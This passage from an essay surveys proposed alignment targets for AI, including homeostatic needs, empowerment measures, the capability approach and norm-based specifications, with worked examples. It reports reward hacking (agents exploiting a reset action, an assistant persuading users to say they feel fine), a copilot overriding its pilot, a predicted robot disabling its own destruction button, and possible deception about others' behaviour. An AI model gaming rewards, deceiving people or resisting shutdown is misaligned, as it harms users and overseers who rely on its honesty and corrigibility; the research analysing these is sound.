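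These examples show that a model can exceed a limit even when its instructions state the limit and its feedback shows its reward falling. They don't show how often this happens, because the paper presents selected failures without overall scores. Both models are small and date from 2024, and current models may do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency to continue patterns in the model's own earlier answers and a bias towards maximising that comes from training. These causes would need different remedies, since a shorter history might break a pattern of rising consumption but wouldn't remove a general bias towards maximising.

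Averages can hide such failures. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) points out that the first quantity may run away in one trial and the second in another, so the model looks balanced when the trials are combined. A developer who checked only average need satisfaction across users could likewise miss that some people were overfed and others hungry.

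A system may balance needs better if it keeps them separate internally. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compared agents that had a separate module for each need with agents that learned from a single combined reward. The modular agents balanced their needs faster and kept them balanced better after conditions changed. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, study rules that combine objectives by giving more weight to the one doing worst. Applied to one person's needs, this resembles giving priority to the hungriest person in a group.

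A cap on the reward doesn't prevent a system from gaming it, either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three simulated needs that grew over time. They earned a reward of up to 0.75 per attempt for relieving these needs, and a further reward for reaching the goal. Some agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

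The agents could have earned more by reaching the goal than by giving up on it. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned at least 1.46, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn no more than 0.75. The easy relief seems to have kept the learning algorithm from finding the better route, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

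An assistant would be doing the equivalent of the reset if it improved the measured level without helping the person, for example by persuading a lonely user to report that he feels fine. A threshold limits how much the system can gain from this but doesn't stop it from learning to do it. The comparison is loose because Metoyer's agents were small and tracked their own needs instead of other people's.

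It also matters whether the system is rewarded for keeping shortfalls low or for each act of relief. When Metoyer gave agents a fixed reward for each event, without a cap, all 20 runs produced agents that kept repeating the rewarded events, with about 297 key pick-ups per attempt. A relief system rewarded for every meal it gave to a hungry person could gain by letting Ana go hungry again. Penalizing it for each new shortfall removes that gain, because it loses 500 when she falls 500 short and gains only 500 when it feeds her. Metoyer's capped reward worked this way, yet when needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs on the door task still ended with agents stuck in such cycles, even though they lost reward by repeating them. No runs ended this way in a second task, where agents learned faster.

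## Protecting options instead of listing needs

A system that brings Ben antibiotics and accepts his refusal has protected one of his options, even though his wound stays infected. Some researchers would make protecting options the whole target. An AI system would try to keep people able to do many different things, and nobody would have to specify which of those things they want or need. If this worked, developers could avoid both the customs reflected in people's preferences and the arguments over what counts as harm.

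### Fasting and starving

The best-known theory of this kind is the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) illustrates it by comparing someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Neither gets enough food, so a measure of nourishment would score them the same, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Sen calls being well nourished a functioning, which is something a person achieves, and the option to be well nourished a capability. A government that followed this approach would make sure everyone could eat well but would still let people fast.

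Some options are not worth protecting. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which conflicts with human flourishing. Nussbaum therefore picks out ten central capabilities, without which she thinks a life falls short of human dignity: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She wants governments to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each, though Ratti and Graves find it unclear where the threshold lies.

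In *Aristotelian Social Democracy* (1990), Nussbaum called her conception of the good "thick" and "vague", to contrast it with Rawls's thin theory. It is thick because it names valuable parts of life, such as play, whereas Rawls lists all-purpose means such as income. It is vague because each item is an outline that societies can fill in differently, so play might mean football in one place and card games in another. Vagueness makes the list easier to accept across cultures, but it leaves a developer with Soper's dilemma, because an AI system needs the details that the outlines omit.

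Nussbaum accepts that her list rests on values. Ratti and Graves quote her statement that the approach "is evaluative and ethical from the start", and she doesn't derive it from a theory of human nature. But her judgements don't depend on what other people expect, so she would include bodily integrity for women even in a society where nobody thought they should have it. Social norms are more likely to enter when someone applies the list, for example when deciding how much control over her surroundings a daughter-in-law must have.

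### A formal version for AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a mathematical model of how AI can help or wrong a person. They describe the life a person leads as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is her resources, c is her own characteristics, such as her health and whether she can read, and s is the conditions of her society, including its social norms. The function f is the way she uses what she has, and b is the resulting set of functionings. At any moment she can choose x and f, but not c or s. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b she can achieve. Her real freedom, Q*, contains only each b in Q that reaches the minimum on every fundamental capability at once.

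The woman who eats last may be unable to meet every threshold at once. She could take four rotis with the men and be well fed but at odds with the family, or wait and keep the peace on two. If the quarrel would push her below the minimum for affiliation, neither life is above every threshold, so Q* is empty. The model therefore doesn't count her as free to eat just because food is within reach. It treats the custom as a fact about her circumstances, and a helper can choose between giving her more food and trying to change the custom. London and Heidari say this choice is always an ethical question.

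The thresholds can vary with a person's characteristics, such as a profound disability, but not with her society, so her village can't lower the standard by expecting women to manage on less. Someone still has to set the thresholds and define the function that converts a life into levels of each capability. For affiliation, the function must measure how bad a family quarrel is, which depends partly on what the family's customs mean to her.

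London and Heidari derive two limits on what an AI system may do to people. It must not empty anyone's Q* or take away the best lives open to them by the standards of their own considered plans. They also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone adds something to Q, but for most people it does not improve a basic capability or advance a life plan.

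The model is a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend it for automated use and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties in automating it. A developer who wants something a computer can maximise needs a different approach.

### Counting the places Ana can reach

Empowerment is a formal measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. (It is unrelated to the measure of disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues applied to Claude conversations.) Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition, which dates from 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions A and the state S that the world is in after a fixed number of steps:

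empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of H(S) − H(S | A)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is high when many different states are possible, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows what the person did. Subtracting H(S | A) from H(S) removes the variety that the person doesn't control. Someone adrift on a raft may end up in any of sixteen places, but her empowerment is zero if nothing she does affects where she ends up.

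In a deterministic world, each course of action leads to exactly one state, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is greatest when she is equally likely to end up in each state she can reach. Empowerment is then simply

log2(number of reachable states)

Suppose Ana, who is ill, can reach four places in the flooded town: her house, the shop, the school and the church. Her options then measure log2(4) = 2 bits. A robot has time to clear only one of two blocked passages. One leads to a corridor with twelve empty storerooms, and the other to a clinic.

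| Passage cleared | Places Ana can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corridor with twelve storerooms | 16 | 4 bits |
| Clinic | 5 | 2.3 bits |

A robot that maximises her empowerment clears the corridor. London and Heidari would call the storerooms a trivial benefit and the clinic a meaningful one, but channel capacity does not distinguish between them. Because empowerment does not specify what people need, it only counts her options and omits the judgement Sen and Nussbaum make about which options matter.

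### Assistants in simple games

A measure that fails in an invented case can still be useful in practice. Du and colleagues added a person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's ordinary reward. They first tested this in a small grid where blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it wasn't given the goal's location.

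The alternative assistant inferred the person's goal from their movements. When the person started in the centre, surrounded by four blocks, this assistant always succeeded if it had two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded in 55% of trials if the true goal was missing from its candidates, and in 50% if every square was a candidate. Sometimes it put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further information. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference worked perfectly.

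Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers used the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations as a stand-in. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a bonus for this spread, and 17% of the time without it. But when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the craft under control but prevented the pilot from landing.

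*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) raises the same problem outside games. People often use their options in ways that close some of them off. A family that has a child, for example, gives up many options, including most of the places it could go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to prevent families from having children.

The method in that paper partly avoids this problem by measuring "effective empowerment". This is how much a person's actual choices affect later states, rather than how much she could affect them if she chose her actions to have the greatest possible influence. The method trains neural networks to predict later states with and without the person's action as an input. The assistant earns reward when including the action improves the prediction.

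In the grid, this matched the older method with two blocks and did much better with five or more, where the older assistant did worse than one that moved at random. The researchers also tested it in versions of Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred rewards | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
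|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

This is decent evidence that an assistant can be useful without knowing what its partner wants, at least when the partner is a program trained to imitate human players. The experiments included no real people. The margin over a random assistant in two of the kitchens also suggests that an assistant in a small kitchen helps largely by staying out of its partner's way.

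Effective empowerment changes the result for Ana too. Suppose she goes to each of her four places equally often and would visit the clinic one day in a hundred. Clearing the way to the clinic adds 0.06 bits, while twelve storerooms she never enters add nothing, so the robot would choose the clinic. But a café she visited as often as the shop would add 0.32 bits, about five times as much as the clinic. The measure now depends on how often people use each option, which brings their habits back in and is a poor guide to how badly they need it.

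The paper offers a proof that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward for the person, averaged over all the goals she might have. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every possible state, in which case the twelve storerooms would deserve twelve times the weight of the clinic.

### A coding assistant that stops early

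*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. When the next few lines are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. An assistant can therefore empower her by writing the predictable part and stopping where she has a decision to make.

To train such an assistant, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points. From each cut they took the longest continuation that satisfied

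−log2(probability of the continuation) < η

A language model supplied the probability, and the researchers chose the threshold η. With η = 4, the training text continues until its probability falls to about 6%. The method needs no ratings, so it can't introduce raters' customs.

In simulations, a second language model played the programmer. Assistants trained in this way raised its success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on ordinary continuations. Eighteen people then used both the new assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, and 78% said they would rather use the new one. The participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

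The new assistant also made a third fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may simply have preferred being interrupted less. The simulations suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because an assistant limited to 10 tokens had a similar acceptance rate with two of the three models tested but led to fewer correct programs. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only competitive programming problems. They also relied on people's preferences to judge the new assistant, asking them which assistant they preferred.

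Predictable code is mostly harmless, but predictable text about people's lives often reflects social norms. A wedding-planning assistant trained in the same way would fill in whatever most plans contain and leave the bride only the decisions that are hard to predict. If nearly every plan in the training text had the bride lose weight, the assistant would add weight loss to her plan without asking, even if it let her choose the flowers.

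### Ana's passage and Ben's door

An assistant that expands one person's options can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment disempowered a bystander. Maximising the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, it raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's.

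A robot that maximizes the sum can still sacrifice one person to another. Suppose the only way to clear Ana's corridor is to push the rubble against Ben's door. Ana goes from 2 bits to 4, and Ben, who could choose between two places, goes from 1 bit to 0. The total rises from 3 to 4, so the robot traps Ben.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that would prevent this. They begin with the probability C that a person attains a given goal, discounted for delay. A goal is any condition of the world that she might want. Her individual power is

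I = log2(sum of C² over all her possible goals)

If she can choose among k goals and be certain of attaining whichever she picks, I equals log2(k), as before. Squaring C favours reliable options, so four goals that she would attain half the time count for no more than one that is certain. (The exponent of 2 is their suggestion, and their axioms allow any number above 1.) They then combine people's power as

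P = −log2(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The number ξ sets how strongly the measure protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, clearing the corridor at Ben's expense lowers P from 0.42 to −0.09, so the robot leaves the rubble. A larger ξ prevents gains to larger groups from outweighing Ben's loss. With ξ = 3, no gain to seven other people who each start with 1 bit could make up for Ben losing his last bit.

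The full objective also adds up power over time and penalises uncertainty and sharp drops. Heitzig and Potham derive it from axioms and analyse toy cases, but report no experiments. They predict some attractive behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before doing something irreversible. A less attractive prediction is that, for most settings in one toy case, the robot lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help.

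### Where social norms enter

The formula for P depends on a view about fairness. Like the rules for sharing food between Ana and Ben, this view does not have to be a social norm. Norms are more likely to enter the model through the parts that determine what counts as an option.

One such part is the way the model divides the world into states. Du and colleagues give an example with four doors, in which opening one of them adds nothing because it leads to the same place as another. In a grid, everyone can agree on what the same place is. In Ana's town, the answer depends on how finely the model describes things:

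| What the model counts as different | Corridor cleared | Clinic reached |
|---|---|---|
| Every room | 16 states, 4 bits | 5 states, 2.3 bits |
| Uses of a room, so all the storerooms are alike | 5 states, 2.3 bits | 5 states, 2.3 bits |
| Uses of a room, with 13 treatments at the clinic counted separately | 5 states, 2.3 bits | 17 states, 4.1 bits |

The robot clears the corridor under the first description, clears the way to the clinic under the last, and has no preference under those in between. The last description is the most sensible, but only because people care more about the difference between a splint and an antibiotic than about which empty room they are in. A model that learned its descriptions from human writing would also learn which differences matter to the writers. For example, it might represent the bride's dress sizes in detail but treat all ways of being tired as one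 state.

Heitzig and Potham have a similar difficulty with their set of possible goals. They suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about generic human goals, which avoids guessing what any particular person wants. But the generic goals a language model has learned for a young woman may include marriage and omit owning land.

The time horizon matters as much. In Du and colleagues' definition, the developer chooses how many steps ahead to look. Suppose Ana will die within a month unless the clinic treats her. If the robot looks one day ahead, it clears the corridor, which gives her 4 bits. If it looks two months ahead, the corridor gives her 0 bits, because she will be dead whichever rooms she visits, and the clinic gives her 2.3 bits.

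The best argument for replacing a list of needs with empowerment is that being alive, mobile and able to think is useful for almost anything, so a system that looks far enough ahead will protect these things even if nobody lists them. Doyal and Gough defend health and autonomy on similar grounds, as preconditions for taking part in any form of life. The argument doesn't cover needs that can go unmet without changing a person's options. Treating a pain that never stops Ana from doing anything would add no bits to her empowerment, and neither would a friend's company.

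Measuring options over a long horizon also counts against permanent commitments. The nun who promises obedience gives up most of her options for life, so a system that maximised them would advise her against it. A society that honours vows and one that admires keeping options open would disagree about whether that is good advice, and maximising options builds in the second society's view.

The model of human behaviour includes norms as facts. A measure based on channel capacity counts everything the woman who eats last could physically do, including eating alongside the men. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on what she would actually do if she had a given goal. If fear would keep her waiting even when she wanted four rotis, that goal counts as out of reach, so the measure correctly treats the custom as a limit on her power. Effective empowerment handles her case worst, because she always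 waits, so her choice at dinner carries no information and adds nothing to her score. The same would be true if the in-laws relented and she kept waiting out of habit.

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, because people plan on others following those norms. This would be conditioning on a norm. They also warn that the robot might deceive people about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would leave everyone with less power. For example, it might tell each receptionist that most women in her city had already stopped lightening their skin, which would become true if enough of them believed it.

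Finally, many options exist only by convention. When the sister in the city signs a lease, the immediate physical change is some ink on a page. She can live in the flat because the landlord and the courts treat her signature as binding. In a place where they accepted only a husband's signature, hers would not get her the flat. A model that recorded only where people and objects are would miss much of what she gained by signing. To count contracts, votes and marriages as options, the model has to include the conventions behind them.

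Once it does, conventions can also inflate the count. If the town created twelve honorary titles and let Ana choose any or none of them, her options would increase at least as much as if the robot had cleared the corridor. A system that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to promote such titles, even though they would do no more for her illness than the storerooms would.

### Choices that anyone can inspect

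Defenders of empowerment can reply that every model involves choices like these and that anyone can inspect theirs. Heitzig and Potham label six numbers in their objective "normative parameters" and explain what each one does. A critic who thinks the measure does too little for the powerless can ask for a larger ξ. Critics can't make that kind of request about a reward model, because the raters' customs are hidden in a single score.

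This is a real advantage, but the effects of a visible number can be hard to foresee. Few people who approved the exponent of 2 in the formula for individual power would have guessed that it leads the robot to offer more options than a higher exponent would. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options the robot would offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. If her choices follow a Bradley-Terry pattern, with a gap of 3 between the option she wants and each of the others, the robot would offer about 19 options, and she would pick the one she wants only 53% of the time. With an exponent of 5, it would offer about five, and she would pick the one she wants 83% of the time.

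The parts of the model where norms are most likely to enter are also much harder to inspect. Anyone can read ξ, but in any system that dealt with ordinary life, large neural networks would produce the division of the world into states, the set of possible goals and the model of human behaviour. Finding out whether such a network treats owning land as a possible goal for a woman would take the same kind of audit that researchers now carry out on reward models.

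A developer who could see everything would still have to decide what to change. Heitzig and Potham mention that their sum over goals could weight some goals more than others. In Ana's town, with a one-day horizon and every other place weighted at 1, the robot would clear the way to the clinic only if reaching it had a weight of more than 12. The developer could base that weight on preference, measured by how often people choose clinics over storerooms, or on need, measured by what happens to sick people who can't reach a clinic.

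## Specifications that include social norms on purpose

Whoever sets the weight on Ana's clinic makes a judgement that other people may dispute, and counting options instead of needs doesn't avoid that judgement. Some researchers conclude that developers should stop looking for a target free of norms. Instead of adopting whatever norms raters hold, developers would deliberately put norms into the specification and give reasons for their choices.

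### Where preferences come from

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton set out the fullest version of this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They begin by noting that a preference only ranks one option above another. The ranking may mean that a person tends to choose the first option, likes it more or judges it better overall. Without the reason for the ranking, a system can't determine whether it should hold in a new situation.

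In their model, a person makes a decision in three stages. She first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, most of which are thick concepts such as health. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which produces her preference, and finally she decides. The bride might rate the crash diet badly for health but well for the photographs and for pleasing her aunts, and she might give pleasing them a lot of weight this month and very little in any other. A system that had learned only that she prefers the diet could go on recommending it after the wedding, while one that had learned the separate ratings could take into account that pleasing her aunts now mattered much less to her.

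The weighing can also fail to produce an answer. A person may have to choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. A reward model still has to give each option a number, and a needs-based system that put material security first would rank the second country higher, even though she couldn't rank them herself.

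Other people influence the ratings and the weights. A person may follow a norm only because it is convenient, as the job applicant does when she puts on a suit, or because the norm is part of what she wants, as when a feminist wants to uphold equality. Economists can write utility functions that include norms and other people's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that these functions take the resulting preferences as given. The functions offer no way to judge whether a norm is a good influence on the person.

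### Standards for a role

Their alternative is to give each AI system standards that suit its job. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and they suggest several things this could involve. The assistant should admit uncertainty about what a person values. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her choose without claiming to know which is best. Her lasting values can take priority over a passing request, and the assistant should let those values change without manipulating her. It might also refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

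This approach encodes norms for the assistant's conduct, not for the user's life. A specification can require the assistant to be honest and to treat the expectation that brides be slim as a fact about one user's family. A supporter of the needs proposal could accept norms of this kind.

But the standards are less neutral than they seem. In many places, a village elder who refused to say which option was best would be doing his job badly. Societies that highly value self-direction expect advisers to stay agnostic, and this standard resembles the ideal of autonomy that Sharma and colleagues used to rate Claude's conversations.

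Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, largely for practical reasons, that the people affected by an AI system negotiate its standards. Developers have little incentive to build an AI that serves everyone impartially, and people can agree on a few limits more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. If groups can't agree on standards for a system that affects hardly anyone but its user, each group can run its own version. When negotiation would be too slow, a system could work out what the parties would have agreed to, which researchers call virtual bargaining.

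*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to rules, treating them as stored results of such bargaining. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. A system that understood why people would agree to the rule could recognise this, but one that had only memorised the sign would keep everyone else out.

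### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask what form the values and norms in a specification should take. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, with what people value. They think information about those values gets lost between users, companies and markets. For example, a platform reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to daily active users, which the market then reduces to quarterly revenue.

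One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value or norm and record how it relates to other values and what justifies it. Its proponents compare such a model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but leaves them free to decide what to say. Preferences don't record justifications, and while written rules can include them, plain text has no structure that distinguishes a value from a slogan.

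Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. Participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Three ways of recording their views give very different results:

| Form | What the researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Preference | Advising her to keep the baby ranks above advising an abortion |
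| Plain text | "Follow Biblical teachings" |
| Thick model | When advising her, look for chances to consult trusted mentors with more life experience |

To get the third kind of answer, the researchers had a language model interview participants about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Participants then judged whether a person in that situation would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another. The researchers combined the judgements into a graph to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

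This is good evidence that people with opposed preferences can accept the same wording. It is weaker evidence that they agree on what to do, because a trusted mentor might be a priest or a midwife, and the choice between them could largely decide the advice. Soper's dilemma applies to values as well as needs. The winning values are also sentences that a language model has to interpret, so the method is closer to plain text than it appears in the table. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

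The method counts something as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something else. This excludes acquiring wealth, but it might also exclude much of what a needs theorist cares about. A hungry woman who checks how much flour is left, for example, is attending to a means. A developer who relied on this filter would need another way to protect her food. Edelman and colleagues also classify London and Heidari's model of capabilities as thick, so not every thick model has this gap.

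Thick models do have an advantage with norms that give an action its meaning. In some places, people bow to express respect. A preference model has to explain a bow as privately rewarding or as a means to some later benefit. A model that included the bow's meaning could infer that someone who can't bow needs another way to show respect.

### Appropriateness without a shared core

Moral graphs are meant to find values that people who disagree can endorse together. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that looking for a shared core of values is useful. They define appropriateness as the guidance people take from their community about how to act, dress and speak in a given setting. Among strangers, this guidance comes from norms, some of which nobody can state exactly, such as how close to stand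 to someone in conversation.

This approach follows the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each person learns one thick morality as a whole, rather than starting from a morality shared by all humanity and adding local details. On his view, people can't easily tell which parts of their morality other cultures share. Breaking a purely local rule can feel as bad as breaking a universal one. If this is right, a developer can't separate basic needs from customs by asking people which rules they feel most strongly about.

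Leibo and colleagues conclude that a morality acceptable to everyone would have to be thin, if one exists at all. They prefer to ask how groups with different thick moralities can live together. Any shared AI system will please some groups and disappoint others, so they care most about the norms and institutions that settle conflicts and keep the losers involved. They also prefer many AI systems, each adapted to a community, to one assistant that talks like a corporate customer service representative everywhere.

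They argue that even an aim that looks thin becomes contested once it competes with other uses of resources. Nobody wants AI to kill everyone, but people disagree about whether to spend money on preventing this or on caring for the sick. Similarly, a village may agree that everyone has to eat and still set aside grain for a festival. The argument shows that people dispute how much priority a need should have, not whether it is a need. This is a reason against a system that always puts needs first, but only a weak objection to the list of needs.

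### Rules that seem pointless

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a reason to hesitate before leaving rules that do nobody any good out of a specification, as a supporter of a thin account might propose. In the paper, a rule is "silly" if a person who follows it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. A speed limit is an "important" rule because other people are safer when a driver keeps to it.

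One example comes from the Awá, a people of Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, except for one man who uses bright ones. He faces mockery and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making from the Awá and kept only the useful steps would break their rules.

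To find out what such rules might do for a group, the researchers simulated groups of 100 members who meet in pairs. One member of each pair is the potential victim of a rule violation, and the other is a bystander. The potential rule-breaker complies only if the bystander punishes violations. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 from compliance and loses 1 from a violation, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know this share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they see.

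Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, but a shock has left everyone less sure of this. In the simulation, members hold a belief equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Meeting one non-punisher lowers a member's estimate from 0.6 to 1.2/3 = 0.4, which gives her a reason to leave a group worth staying in. Silly rules let her observe more bystanders without risking the loss. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, she sees an average of ten bystanders for every important interaction.

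About 75% of the groups with this many silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was good for their members because they were better off leaving. Silly rules helped only when punishing was a small burden and members were unsure of each other. When members were already confident about each other, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them collapsed more often. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to reinforcement learning agents.

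The result suggests that a society could lose something by dropping all its contingent norms at once, even though nobody would be worse off if brides wore red instead of white. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether large numbers of AI systems that ignore silly rules would have a similar effect.

However, the model is little help in judging whether a particular rule is worth the burden it imposes. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers didn't count rule-breakers as group members, and the results leave out the burden that compliance places on them. If the rule were that brides must be slim, the payoffs wouldn't include the bride's hunger.

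### Norms that change

Even well-chosen norms go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user holds values V, and the assistant holds a picture M of those values. E stands for the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions, and it moves over time. At each step,

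change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V) + the pull of neighbours + random exploration

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, α is how strongly it draws the user towards that picture, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. If E moves at a steady speed v and her neighbours change along with her, these equations imply that on average she will trail E by

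(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with a strong pull and a slow update (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05) increases the gap to 0.5. If it updates ten times as fast, the gap is only 0.14. (The numbers are invented.)

Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and warn that users may not notice it. In their model, people use an assistant more when the values it assumes match their own, no matter how outdated both are. Suppose the woman who eats last lives in a village that is beginning to accept shared meals. A meal planner that relied on her past preferences would steer her back towards eating last, and she would probably like its suggestions.

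Her need for food doesn't drift in this way, which is an advantage of aiming at needs. A needs-based system would still have to keep up with customs to choose satisfiers, but outdated information would affect how it fed her, not whether it tried.

An assistant that adapts quickly solves only part of the problem, because E measures how well her values fit the society around her. In a village where nobody questions the custom, the values that fit best include waiting. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claims for their measure and say that resisting society may sometimes be morally necessary.

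### Sorting good norms from bad

The woman who eats last is a hard case for anyone who wants social norms in the specification, because her family follows the custom without quarrelling, yet it leaves her hungry.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many norms are oppressive, and they rely on fair agreement to exclude them. Under the simpler of the two ideas of fairness they discuss, everyone must gain compared with a fair starting position. If the bargaining began from her present position, with no income and nowhere else to live, she might accept two rotis in return for peace. The test therefore rules out the custom only if someone has already judged her starting position unfair.

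Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stricter test, in which developers must be able to justify an AI system's standards to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. She can object that the custom leaves her underfed, while her in-laws can object that they dislike change. Her objection is much stronger because going hungry is a serious harm, so something very like basic need decides the case. But the test also applies to harms other than hunger. If she had enough to eat but still had to eat after the men, she could object that the custom ranks her below them. A list of needs would cover that complaint only if it included respect.

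Virtual bargaining makes both versions less reliable. A language model simulating the negotiation might write a daughter-in-law who agrees to wait, because daughters-in-law in its training text often do. The more definite limit in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* is that an AI agent should not be able to harm others severely or permanently. This is close to the definition of a basic need, although it restricts only the AI's actions, not the family's.

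Edelman and colleagues group the possible filters for values and norms under four headings, and the custom gets through some of them:

| Filter | Does "women eat last" get through? |
|---|---|
| It has the right subject or form, such as being part of living well | Yes, if she regards serving her family as part of a good life |
| It has the right link to practice, such as acceptance by the community or a legitimate origin | Yes on acceptance, but no if legitimacy requires that women had a say |
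| It passes a basic test of fitness, such as being beneficial from several points of view | Not from hers, if having enough to eat counts as a benefit |
| It improves on the alternative, for example by correcting an error | No, if it rests on a mistaken belief that women need less food |

The last two filters exclude the custom partly by using facts about her needs. But needs can't explain every case. Slavery would be wrong even if every slave were healthy and well fed. Edelman and colleagues treat the rejection of slavery as moral progress because a more general principle of universal dignity supports it.

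The distinction between silly and important rules gives the wrong answer here. When food is short, the men gain directly if she eats last, so the custom counts as important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise an AI that can't follow every rule to keep the important ones and compromise on the silly ones. Such an AI would drop the rule about the colour of the wedding dress before it dropped the custom of serving her last. The researchers designed the distinction to help AI systems predict which rules vary between societies, and developers would need another way to judge the rules.

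Leibo and colleagues deny that there is a neutral standpoint for sorting good norms from bad. They still call some norms pathological, including those that leave women with more than their share of unrewarding work. They judge a norm by whether it promotes collective flourishing, which they describe as effective cooperation, adaptation and innovation. Her household cooperates smoothly, so this measure would probably not identify her situation as a problem. They do see a similar problem in politics, where norms against discussing an authoritarian regime can hide how unpopular it is.

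The proposals that give grounds to condemn the custom mostly do so because it harms her. A developer who rejected basic needs as the target might therefore still want a list of them to help decide which norms to include.

### Aligning AI to aspirations

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that an agreement among people with bad values may simply endorse those values. This is their argument for the fixed floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness described earlier. They defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. Local variation belongs above the floor, in language, manners and the many value trade-offs consistent with it.

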